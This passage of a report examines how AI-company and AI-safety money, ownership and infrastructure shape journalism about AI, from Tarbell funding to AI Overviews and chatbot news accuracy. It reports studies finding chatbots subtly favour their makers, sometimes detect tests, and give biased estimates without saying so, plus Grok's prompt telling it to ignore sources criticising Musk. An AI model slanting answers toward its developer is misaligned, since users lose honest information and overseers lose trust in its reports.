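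Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million in donations to the center from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave 89% of the money. The foundation distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%.

Coefficient Giving and Tallinn are known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and Tani describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to the company. About 97% of Tarbell's recorded funding therefore comes from donors with some connection to a company its fellows cover. Critics mention the donors' beliefs more often than these connections, although a financial link to a competitor is a more conventional conflict of interest.

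Tarbell says it has strict firewalls. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, told Semafor that fellows and newsrooms have "total autonomy" and that the centre never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said fellows work under those outlets' editors.

A funder can affect coverage without giving orders. Tarbell interviews applicants before the newsrooms do, so editors choose from people it has already selected, and it designs the training. Its policy is to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but someone who applies to spend a year on AI with a safety-minded organisation is probably more worried about the technology than the average reporter. Tarbell's funding also increases the total amount of AI reporting, which may matter more than the angle of any one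 article.

In *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Washington Examiner, a conservative news site, tries to show that the fellowship affects coverage. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Other subjects included deepfakes, cheating, self-harm and data centre energy use. It also found some positive stories, and noted that the number of fellows had grown from seven to 16 in a year.

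The review gives no count of the articles on each subject and does not compare the fellows with other reporters. Deepfakes, cheating and energy use are standard subjects for AI reporters, and they aren't the main worries of donors who fear human extinction. The critics would have a much stronger case if the fellows wrote about catastrophic risk much more often than other AI reporters at the same outlets.

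Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell after several of its journalists had interviewed him. According to comments on the Manifund page, he found they often asked better questions and made fewer factual errors than more senior reporters. His praise is some evidence of their skill, since he could recognise mistakes about his own work. But he is also a donor who shares many of the other donors' concerns, and they may have to write about his organisation.

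### The complaint to NBC News

The dispute over Tarbell became public because of an October 2025 NBC News story, written by a Tarbell fellow, about OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit critics. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell. After OpenAI complained privately, NBC News added a note about the connection to the article without drawing attention to the change.

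OpenAI was right that there was a conflict. The institute had donated to Tarbell, which paid the reporter, and it had an interest in how the story portrayed it. The amount was small. Manifund lists a single donation of $150,000 from the institute, about 0.6% of Tarbell's recorded funding. But readers could not weigh even a small conflict until NBC News disclosed it, and NBC News should have done so when it published the story.

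The complaint did not show that the money had changed the story. Crosson said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". One executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

Tani took a position between the two sides. He wrote that the fellows had produced real scoops, including stories that were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, but suggested that editors think twice before welcoming reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view on the subject. His employer, Semafor, has had ties to both sides. It had a Tarbell fellow for several weeks in 2025 and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work, and it has had a partnership with Microsoft, according to News Machines.

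In October 2026 Tarbell began funding whole newsrooms as well as individual reporters. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, first reported that Tarbell would give out $10 million by the end of 2027. The first $730,000 went to NPR, with $480,000 for the podcast *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence. *Machine Gods*, which invited two safety researchers fired by OpenAI, therefore depends partly on a funder whose main donor shares many of the researchers' concerns.

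*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the centre had committed only about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years, in sums of $1,000 to $20,000. New grants will normally be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few may run to millions. Casey Newton, co-host of *Machine Gods*, had worked with the centre through his newsletter, Platformer. His co-host, Kevin Roose, told Semafor that the centre had not interfered with editorial decisions.

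*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the centre's priorities, including scrutiny of frontier AI companies, lobbying, incidents, China, jobs and AI's "transformative potential". Newsrooms make all editorial decisions after receiving a grant, but Tarbell decides which proposals to fund. An outlet that wants to investigate the influence of AI safety donors might reasonably wonder whether to apply. Tarbell could convincingly demonstrate its independence by funding such a project.

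### Owners with interests in AI

An owner has more power than a donor, because an owner can replace the editor. Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post in 2013 for $250 million. He founded Amazon and remains its executive chairman, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he had become co-chief executive of an AI start-up, Project Prometheus.

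In October 2024 Bezos stopped The Washington Post from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and NPR reported that more than 250,000 subscribers cancelled. He defended the decision but conceded that, when it came to apparent conflicts, "I am not an ideal owner of The Post". The following February he told the opinion section to support "personal liberties and free markets", a position that bears on AI regulation, and the section's editor resigned.

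The public radio programme *On the Media* linked the endorsement to Bezos's business interests. In WNYC Studios' *Public Broadcasting Is In Danger (Again)*, host Brooke Gladstone noted that Bezos had cut the Post's budget just as Amazon signed a deal for a documentary about Melania Trump. The timing does not prove a connection, and Bezos has denied trading the endorsement for anything. None of this shows that he has interfered with the Post's news reporting on AI.

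The Post has not reliably disclosed conflicts of interest. In October 2025, NPR found that the paper had run three editorials within about two weeks on subjects in which Bezos or Amazon had a financial interest. None of them mentioned that interest when first published. One supported driverless cars in Washington, where Amazon's subsidiary Zoox planned to operate.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, bought Time with his wife, Lynne, for $190 million in 2018. The couple said they would stay out of its journalistic decisions. Salesforce sells AI products and has invested in Anthropic. Time also has a licensing deal with OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. It has had four Tarbell fellows, which ties it to donors who fear what both companies are building. Each of these interests could affect a different story, so they don't offset one another.

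Time revealed in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label disturbing material. The report shows that Time would publish damaging facts about an AI company under Marc Benioff's ownership, but Benioff did not own OpenAI, and Time had not yet signed its licensing deal with the company. A tough investigation of Salesforce, which Benioff runs, would be a better test of Time's independence.

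CBS News belongs to Paramount, which David Ellison took over in August 2025 with financial backing from his father, Larry Ellison, the co-founder and largest shareholder of Oracle. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. The Ellison family therefore stands to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI cannot pay.

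David Ellison appointed Bari Weiss as editor-in-chief of CBS News in October 2025. That December she postponed a *60 Minutes* report on a prison in El Salvador, which aired the next month. The correspondent called the decision political, and Weiss said the report needed more work. The dispute showed that Weiss was ready to intervene in individual stories, though this one was not about AI.

CBS News reported the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and the company's dismissal of its safety researchers. Every major outlet had those stories, so leaving them out would have been conspicuous. If the owners' interests affect coverage, they are more likely to keep the network from starting expensive investigations, such as one into whether OpenAI can afford its contract with Oracle, than to keep it from reporting widely covered news.

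### Whether the money changes coverage

Researchers have found that owners and advertisers can influence news in other industries. In 2019 the political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied local television stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group had bought. They compared how coverage changed at those stations and at others in the same cities, to rule out causes that affected every station in a city at once. The newly bought stations covered more national politics and less local politics, and their coverage shifted to the right.

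Graham Beattie and three colleagues found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly in the previous two years. Advertising contracts, like AI licensing deals, give companies no formal power over the news, so this finding is a reason to take seriously the risk that licensing deals affect coverage. But advertising had long provided a much larger share of newspapers' income than AI licensing does now.

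The evidence on whether AI money affects coverage consists mainly of examples. Neither Tofel nor the Washington Examiner cites a study comparing an outlet's coverage before and after it took the money. Because the dates of many deals are public, researchers could count how often Vox, The Atlantic and Axios investigated OpenAI in the years before and after their agreements, then compare them with similar outlets that had no deal. They would have to account for the large increase in AI news over the same period.

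### Safeguards

Many non-profit newsrooms have written policies that separate fundraising from editing. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* adopts the standard of the Institute for Nonprofit News, which requires a firewall between news decisions and "sources of all revenue". Under ProPublica's *Gift Acceptance Practices*, donors cannot dictate what reporters cover or make a gift conditional on suppressing content. They also cannot see stories before publication, a rule that applies to ProPublica's directors when they donate.

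Policies that separate funding from editorial decisions deal with donors who give orders. They are less useful when an editor guesses what a donor would like, or when a grant pays for coverage of one subject and leaves another without a reporter. They also protect journalists from donors better than from an owner like Jeff Bezos, because an owner can change the policy.

Disclosure takes little effort and can appear in the article itself. Tarbell names donors of more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. But a reader of the NBC News story would have had to look up who paid the reporter, find Tarbell's list of donors, and recognize one of them from the article. A useful note would have said that Tarbell paid the reporter's salary and that one of the groups in the story had donated to Tarbell. Tofel similarly wants newsrooms to name the AI company behind a grant,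 even if the money arrived through a non-profit.

A newsroom with several funders can more easily risk offending one of them. Tofel worries less about gifts from people who have grown rich on AI than about gifts from the companies, because he expects the individual donors to be numerous and to have varied motives. Tarbell does not yet have such a broad base of support. It has 11 recorded funders, but more than $23 million of its $26 million came from Coefficient Giving. A newsroom can still receive both Tarbell and OpenAI money. The Seattle Times, for example, was in the first Lenfest round and is one of Tarbell's partners.

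An outlet can also turn down donations. The Examination, a non-profit newsroom, refuses those that its board considers a conflict of interest with its work, and it avoids anonymous donors and political parties. This rule avoids Tofel's objection to blacklists because it depends on whether the newsroom covers the donor, not on whether it approves of them. It is easiest to keep for an outlet that has other donors. A local paper that refused every AI company and every donor with views on AI might not be able to afford a reporter to cover a nearby data centre.

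## How platforms and chatbots carry the news to readers

A newspaper that investigates an AI company may depend on that company or one of its rivals to reach readers. Google and Microsoft run search engines and chatbots, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk controls both the social network X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions about the news, including news about OpenAI. Journalists who cover AI regularly report on all these companies.

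Relying on platforms and chatbots for news can do three kinds of harm. Readers who get what they want from a summary may never visit the newspaper, which then has less money for reporting. The summary may be wrong. And the company that runs the platform or chatbot could demote or remove a story that embarrasses it. Researchers have good evidence of lost visits and errors, but much less on whether companies deliberately hide stories about themselves.

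### The route from an article to a reader

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI model escaped from its test environment. Google's crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies their text, has to find the article before it can appear in Google's results. When someone searches, ranking software determines how high the article appears. Google also decides whether to put something above the ordinary links, such as a row of recent news articles or an AI Overview, a summary that its Gemini model writes.

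Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google turns AI Overviews off for some news searches, especially about breaking news, but shows them for background questions. A reader who searches for a story about an escaped AI model on the day it is published will therefore probably see news articles, but someone who asks a month later how the model escaped may get an AI summary.

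Whether Google shows an AI Overview also depends on how the search is worded. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026 for their paper *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. AI Overviews appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions and for fewer than 10% of the others. They were also rarer on politically sensitive topics. Google says it holds them back on sensitive or fast-changing subjects, but it does not publish its criteria.

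Google seems to choose sources for its AI Overviews differently from how it ranks ordinary search results. Nearly 30% of the websites that the Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same search. A newspaper that ranks well may therefore be left out of the summary above the results.

On a social network, a news article starts as a link in someone's post. Automatic filters check the link for spam and security threats, and an algorithm then decides which users see the post. The company can change that algorithm at any time. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that use of Facebook for news started growing again after Facebook made publishers' posts more prominent. Facebook had earlier reduced the amount of news its users saw, and could do so again.

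A chatbot determines more of what readers see than a platform does. It may answer from its training data, which may be older than the article, or search the web and pick a few pages to read. It then selects which facts to include and whether to name the newspaper, so a long investigation may reach the reader as two sentences and a small link. The company that built the chatbot influences these choices through training and the system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see.

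### How many people use each route

Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, a survey of dozens of countries, found that 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week in 2026, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% called AI their main source. The growth came mostly from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reports no increase in Britain or the United States. YouTube was used for news by 24%, and Facebook was still the largest social network for news.

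Among the youngest adults, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Chatbots also attract people who already follow the news closely, so most of their users probably still get news from other sources.

Google's AI Overviews reach far more people than chatbots do, because they appear in search results without the user choosing them. Google said in 2025 that more than two billion people used them. For now, this makes them a bigger concern for newspapers than ChatGPT, which gets more attention.

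The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4% said they always or often did so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. But the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten people who used chatbots for news said they regularly clicked through. The true share is probably lower, since people tend to overstate habits that make them look careful.

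### What happens to clicks

Records of what people did are more reliable than their own accounts of it. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. In April, Pew repeated the participants' 68,879 different Google searches to see which produced an AI summary, and 18% did.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

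The summaries did not necessarily cause this difference. Google tends to show them for questions, and someone who asks when OpenAI was founded may not need to open a website anyway. Pew's researchers later tested this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which accounted for each search's length and grammar and for each person's habits. The gap remained, but the researchers did not claim that the summaries caused it.

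In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. A second group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary links per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it.

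That is a fall of 38%. The summaries also made people a third more likely to click on nothing. People did not search more often to compensate, and they clicked on Google's advertisements as much as before. The effect was concentrated in searches where the summary appeared at the top of the page.

The participants were recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research, and all of them used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the effect on phones could differ. The figure covers every kind of website, and news sites may have lost more or less than average. Still, random assignment rules out the main objection to Pew's comparison.

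In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages as Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States. They estimated that the summaries reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. This is smaller than 38%, as expected, because the estimate includes readers who never saw a summary.

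### From lost clicks to lost income

How much a publisher loses depends on how many of its readers come from searches that now show an AI Overview. The table shows this for two imaginary news outlets. The 38% and 42% come from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which 42% of searches triggered a summary. The other inputs are illustrative, including the assumption that the first outlet also gets 42% of its search visits from searches that trigger a summary.

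| Illustrative calculation | Outlet that mainly publishes explainers | Outlet that mainly publishes breaking news |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits a month before AI Overviews | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share from searches that now show one | 42% | 10% |
| Visits affected | 2,100,000 | 500,000 |
| Visits lost, at 38% | 798,000 | 190,000 |
| Monthly income lost, at $20 per thousand visits | $15,960 | $3,800 |
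| Yearly income lost | $191,520 | $45,600 |

If a reporter costs $95,000 a year, the first outlet has lost enough money to pay for two reporters, and the second has lost enough to pay for about half of one. The calculation covers only advertising. People who never visit a site are also unlikely to subscribe or sign up for its newsletter, so the full loss could be larger.

The losses of search traffic that publishers report vary widely. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association, in which the typical member's traffic from Google search was 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The Financial Times reported a fall of 25% to 30% in traffic from search. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because traffic can fall for other reasons and many publishers want Google to pay them.

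The money matters for oversight because AI reporting is expensive. An investigation of a company's safety testing may take months, and the newspaper pays for all of it. The story may continue to attract searches long after publication, when Google is more likely to show a summary.

### Errors between the article and the reader

A newspaper has a problem if AI misreports its story, even if the paper loses no money. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how AI assistants report the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

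At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included citing a page that did not support the claim and giving no source. Important context was missing from 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots.

The 45% figure probably overstates how often chatbots would mislead ordinary users. The journalists worked for the news organisations concerned, and they asked the chatbots to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few people do. The share of answers with significant inaccuracies, 20%, is still bad but is a better guide to how often a reader would learn something false.

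A chatbot's error can damage the original outlet. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, for example, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as the broadcaster's reporting, but linked to a video from a British newspaper. The EBU also cites BBC research in which 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

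The chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and disputed claims. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers about whether President Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Many of the most important AI stories are difficult in these ways. For example, the facts of the Hugging Face break-in came out over several weeks and from several organisations.

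All four companies have replaced their models since then, and the chatbots' answers were already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing.

Newer tests have had mixed results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Three months later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) was more favourable. NPR's reporters asked questions based on false claims, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

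These results are compatible. NPR tested the chatbots with false claims that the fact-checking company NewsGuard had already examined, so the chatbots may have been able to find a published correction. A new story about an AI company often has no such correction, and sometimes only one news outlet has reported the story.

AI Overviews appear more reliable than the chatbots in the EBU's test, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages Google cited for it. The cited pages conflicted with 4% of the claims. Another 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, though some of those claims may be true. Claims citing better websites were not much more faithful to their sources, so a link to a good newspaper does not guarantee that the summary matches the article.

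### Chatbots on their own makers

A chatbot's answer can be factually correct and still favour the company that built it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested for this with 21 models from seven companies and 206 negative news stories about those companies. They gave the models the stories with 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was.

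Finke and Casper adjusted the scores for the model, the story, the type of request and the judge, because some models are more positive than others and some scandals are worse. The adjusted scores measure any extra favourability a model shows towards its own maker. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a model is entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the rest.

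| Company | Estimated favouritism |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No clear evidence |

These effects are modest, but chance is very unlikely to explain the first four. In one case, Claude read a complaint from a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant. That advice may be sensible, so a single reply like this doesn't prove bias. The pattern appears only across thousands of answers, so an ordinary user has no way to notice it.

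The cause is unknown. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by training it on documents employees wrote. In its published guidelines, Anthropic tells Claude to be even-handed on political and social topics, but also to be cautious about actions that could harm Anthropic's reputation. Finke and Casper point out that these two aims can conflict. They also say a model might become loyal to its developer without being trained to.

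For each of the four companies, the newest model tested was the least biased. That could be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. Two Claude models sometimes wrote that the user might be checking whether the model would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic as genuine.

A second set of tests had partly similar results. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, mentioning that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Its answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so they warn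 against using the results to rank companies.

It is still unclear whether a chatbot would find an embarrassing article about its maker, or mention it to a user who asked a general question about the company. This is the most important question for journalism, but Finke and Casper's experiment does not answer it because they gave each model the story. A model could discuss bad news fairly when someone supplies it and still leave it out otherwise.

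At least one chatbot, xAI's Grok, has been instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The public found out in February 2025 because users got Grok to reveal the instruction in its system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without approval and the company had reversed it. Even if that is true, one employee was able to change the information Grok gave users about the company's owner.

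### The power to remove or demote a story

Social networks can also remove news directly, as Meta has done across Canada in a dispute over payments. It is much harder to show that a company has used this power to suppress reporting on itself.

On April 4, 2024, Facebook blocked links to the Kansas Reflector, a non-profit news site, and removed every post that linked to it. The site had just published a column criticising Facebook for how it treated posts about a climate documentary. Facebook told users that the site was a cybersecurity threat. It restored most links after about seven hours. The Kansas Reflector quoted a public post in which Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised and called the block an error that "had nothing to do with" the criticism.

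The column itself stayed blocked. ABC17 News' *Meta is accused of censoring a non-profit newspaper and an independent journalist* reports that users who tried to share it the next day saw a warning that it broke Meta's rules. Meta also removed posts from other news sites for a few hours. According to Linn County Journal's *Facebook apologizes for blocking Kansas Reflector*, Stone blamed "a mistaken security issue" and would not say how it happened.

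The timing is suspicious, and so is the fact that the one critical column stayed blocked longer than the rest of the website. But an error is also plausible, because blocking a whole website is a clumsy way to hide one column, and the block brought the column far more attention. Only Meta has the records that could show whether the block was deliberate.

In December 2022 X, then called Twitter, suspended several journalists who covered Elon Musk, its new owner. Musk accused them of sharing his location. The company restored most of the accounts within days. In August 2023 The Washington Post found that X was delaying links to The New York Times, Reuters and some competing social networks by about five seconds. Musk had publicly attacked several of these organisations, but X did not explain the delay. X began to remove it after the article appeared.

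None of these incidents involved an investigation of an AI company, but they show that a distributor can block a critical article or slow a newspaper's links without warning, and that people notice when the effect is obvious. Moving an article from third to ninth in search results would be much harder to detect, because rankings change constantly and Google does not publish the reasons.

Google can demote stories about itself, but the studies of AI Overviews do not show that it has. Xu and colleagues sorted searches by topic and did not compare stories about Google with stories about its rivals. Researchers could test this by searching for similar scandals at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on several search engines and checking whether each engine ranks its owner's scandals lower than the others do.

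### The platforms' reply, and the cost of blocking

Platform companies argue that they send publishers large audiences at no charge. This is true, which is why losing search traffic hurts publishers so much. A small outlet with a good story about an AI company can reach people who have never heard of the outlet, which would have been very difficult when readers depended on newspapers sold locally.

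Many chatbot users like news summaries. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of those who used chatbots for news wanted more depth or explanation, and 39% said chatbots were faster than other sources. A third used them to judge whether a news source was reliable. These are real benefits, especially for a subject as technical as AI.

The evidence for Google's summaries is weaker. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose AI Overviews disappeared were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily. Google has also claimed that visitors who click through from pages with summaries are more valuable to websites, but in Agarwal and Sen's later results, these visitors neither stayed longer nor were less likely to leave at once.

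Companies point out that publishers can refuse to let their sites be crawled. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers not to visit. OpenAI uses different crawlers for training its models and for ChatGPT's search, so a newspaper can block one and allow the other. Compliance is voluntary, and the European Broadcasting Union complains that AI assistants still often use news content without permission.

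Refusing Google is riskier because AI Overviews are tied to its ordinary search system, so a newspaper that blocks Google's main crawler can disappear from search results too. It can instead limit how much text Google may quote, but this also shortens the description under its ordinary links, which may put readers off. British regulators have proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews.

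Even a clean way to opt out of Google's summaries would help a single newspaper very little. Google could still write the summary from other websites, and readers would still see it before the newspaper's link. The newspaper would also lose its citation in the summary, but such citations produced only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. They add that nobody knows whether opting out would eventually hurt a publisher's search ranking.

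Blocking may also leave AI answers with worse sources. Suppose every newspaper that investigates OpenAI kept its articles from ChatGPT. A user who asked about a safety incident might get an answer drawn mainly from OpenAI's own blog posts, which the company has good reason to leave open to crawlers. Blocking would protect the newspapers' work, but the user would learn less about OpenAI.

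## News organisations' reliance on AI companies' tools

The companies that control how readers find the news also supply many of the tools journalists use to produce it. A reporter investigating OpenAI, Google or Amazon might use OpenAI's software to transcribe an interview, a Google program to search leaked documents and Amazon's servers to store her notes.

### What newsrooms rent

The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. About half (49%) used AI at least monthly to transcribe or caption recordings, a third used it to translate, and 22% used it to research stories. Most (57%) said their main outlet used only tools made by other companies, 9% said it used only tools it had built, and the rest said it used both.

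For Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon interviewed 134 people at 35 news organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, along with 36 outside experts. He found products from Google, Amazon and Microsoft almost everywhere. The Washington Post used an Amazon service to extract data from scanned documents for investigations. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German newspaper, ran its website on Microsoft's cloud and used Google's AI to predict which articles would do best behind its paywall.

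Newsrooms that build their own AI usually run it on cloud services, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet, so they often still pay Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Publishing systems can also make newsrooms dependent on these companies. AlgoSoc's *Independent media has an infrastructural problem* (2025), an opinion article from a Dutch research programme, describes a small outlet that adopted a WordPress publishing service and found it had to use Amazon's cloud as well.

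### The idea of infrastructure capture

In 2018 the journalism scholar Efrat Nechushtai named this kind of dependence "infrastructure capture", in which a news organisation cannot work without the services of a company it is supposed to scrutinise. Economists already used "capture" for regulators who end up serving the industry they regulate. Nechushtai was mainly concerned with Google and Facebook, which supplied most of the readers of online news. The two companies' reporting tools were not yet essential, and journalists still covered both companies mostly through interviews and documents.

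Simon applied the idea to AI in *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2022). He argued that technology companies already controlled much of the distribution of news, and that AI could give them similar control over its production. He treated capture as a matter of degree, since an outlet may depend on a supplier for one task but not others. The argument was largely theoretical, and he used his interviews to test it.

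According to the interviews, newsrooms rented AI because they could not afford the computing power, had too little data to train large models, and could not match technology companies' salaries. Some managers also saw no reason to build what they could buy. "We can't build everything from scratch," one British executive said, adding that news organisations shouldn't try.

In a related article based on 121 interviews with news workers, Simon concluded that AI both deepens publishers' dependence and changes it. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI and journalism, quotes his finding that AI worsens existing dependence in distribution and adds new dependence in production. About a quarter of Simon's interviewees were unworried and compared the suppliers to utility companies.

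Simon's sample included no local news outlets, and he did most of the interviews before or just after ChatGPT's release. Interviews can show that newsrooms depend on these companies, but not whether that dependence changed their coverage of the companies.

### Who decides what a tool values

*Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies* (van Drunen, 2025) argues that the most pressing threat to media freedom is that news organisations lose control over the values built into their tools. M.Z. van Drunen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the word "capture" draws too much attention to deliberate interference. News organisations can lose this control even if the supplier has no interest in the news. Whoever makes a document-search tool has to decide which patterns it highlights, and those decisions affect which stories a reporter notices.

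The paper distinguishes several layers of infrastructure:

| Layer | Examples | Effect on the news |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial tools | Document search, fact-checking, summaries, article recommendations | Influence what journalists find and write, and what readers see |
| Supporting tools | Paywalls, advertising systems, audience figures | Influence which stories look successful and who can read them |
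| Resources for building and running AI | Models, training data, cloud services, staff training, innovation grants | Limit which tools a newsroom can build or choose |

Newsrooms remain dependent on AI companies because they cannot see how a supplier's tool works, find it hard to switch to another, and lack the resources to build a better one. European law covers some of these problems, but van Drunen finds it inadequate.

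Van Drunen found little research alleging that AI companies use their tools to stifle critical reporting. A company could do this only if journalists used its tools to investigate it, and most reporting on AI companies still relied on traditional methods. In the research van Drunen reviewed, the main threat to journalists' role as watchdogs came from the companies' grants.

That research predates the 2024 American election, and journalists now use AI for more of their work. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) studied four large Norwegian news organisations during the 2025 election campaign. Staff used AI to suggest story ideas, research the background, write interview questions and draft articles. The newspaper VG told its journalists to discuss every new idea with an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. A reporter at a newspaper with this rule might have to discuss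 an idea for a story about OpenAI with a model made by OpenAI or one of its competitors first.

The slight favouritism that Finke and Casper found in some chatbots makes this reliance more worrying. A reporter who asked Claude to summarise a long Anthropic risk report might get a summary that slightly favours the company. Nobody has documented this happening in a newsroom, and a careful reporter would read the important passages herself.

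Human review is the usual safeguard. Digiday's *From fringe to frontline* reports, for example, that the Financial Times tested short AI summaries that editors checked before publication. But an editor can spot a false sentence more easily than an omission, especially if she has not read the original closely.

Reisjå and Løvlie also fear that journalists who use AI heavily will lose the expertise they need to check it. They base this on 13 interviews with nine people and did not measure anyone's skills. Reisjå was on leave from one of the four organisations, the public broadcaster NRK. This helped her get access, but she and Løvlie acknowledge that it could also have biased the study.

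### Prices after a subsidised start

AI companies often give newsrooms credits for their products, or sell them subscriptions for less than heavy use would otherwise cost. In *Journalism escapes the AI subsidy trap*, Grut (2026) expects these subsidies to end as the companies go public and need to make money. Credits and partnerships often last only a year or two.

In June 2026 GitHub began charging for its programming assistant, Copilot, based on usage. Grut writes that some heavy users of flat-rate subscriptions pay as little as a few percent of what the same usage would cost at list price.

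Suppose a newsroom buys 20 subscriptions at $30 a month, or $7,200 a year. If that covers 5% of what its staff's usage would cost at list price, metered billing would raise the annual cost to $144,000, which is more than most reporters earn. This is close to a worst case, because the heaviest users are often programmers who run AI agents for hours. A journalist who transcribes a few interviews a week uses far less.

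A supplier can also withdraw a tool. The Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times used Graphiq, which made interactive charts with the help of AI, until Amazon bought the company in 2017 and ended the service for newsrooms. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic cut off worldwide access to its newest models because of an American export-control directive, then restored it weeks later. Neither withdrawal was a punishment for critical coverage, but a newsroom that loses a tool in the middle of an investigation has much the same problem whatever the reason.

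Newsrooms have already lost access to tools, but a sharp rise in what they pay for AI is still mostly a prediction. No source describes an AI company charging an outlet more because of its reporting.

### A source's interview on her employer's servers

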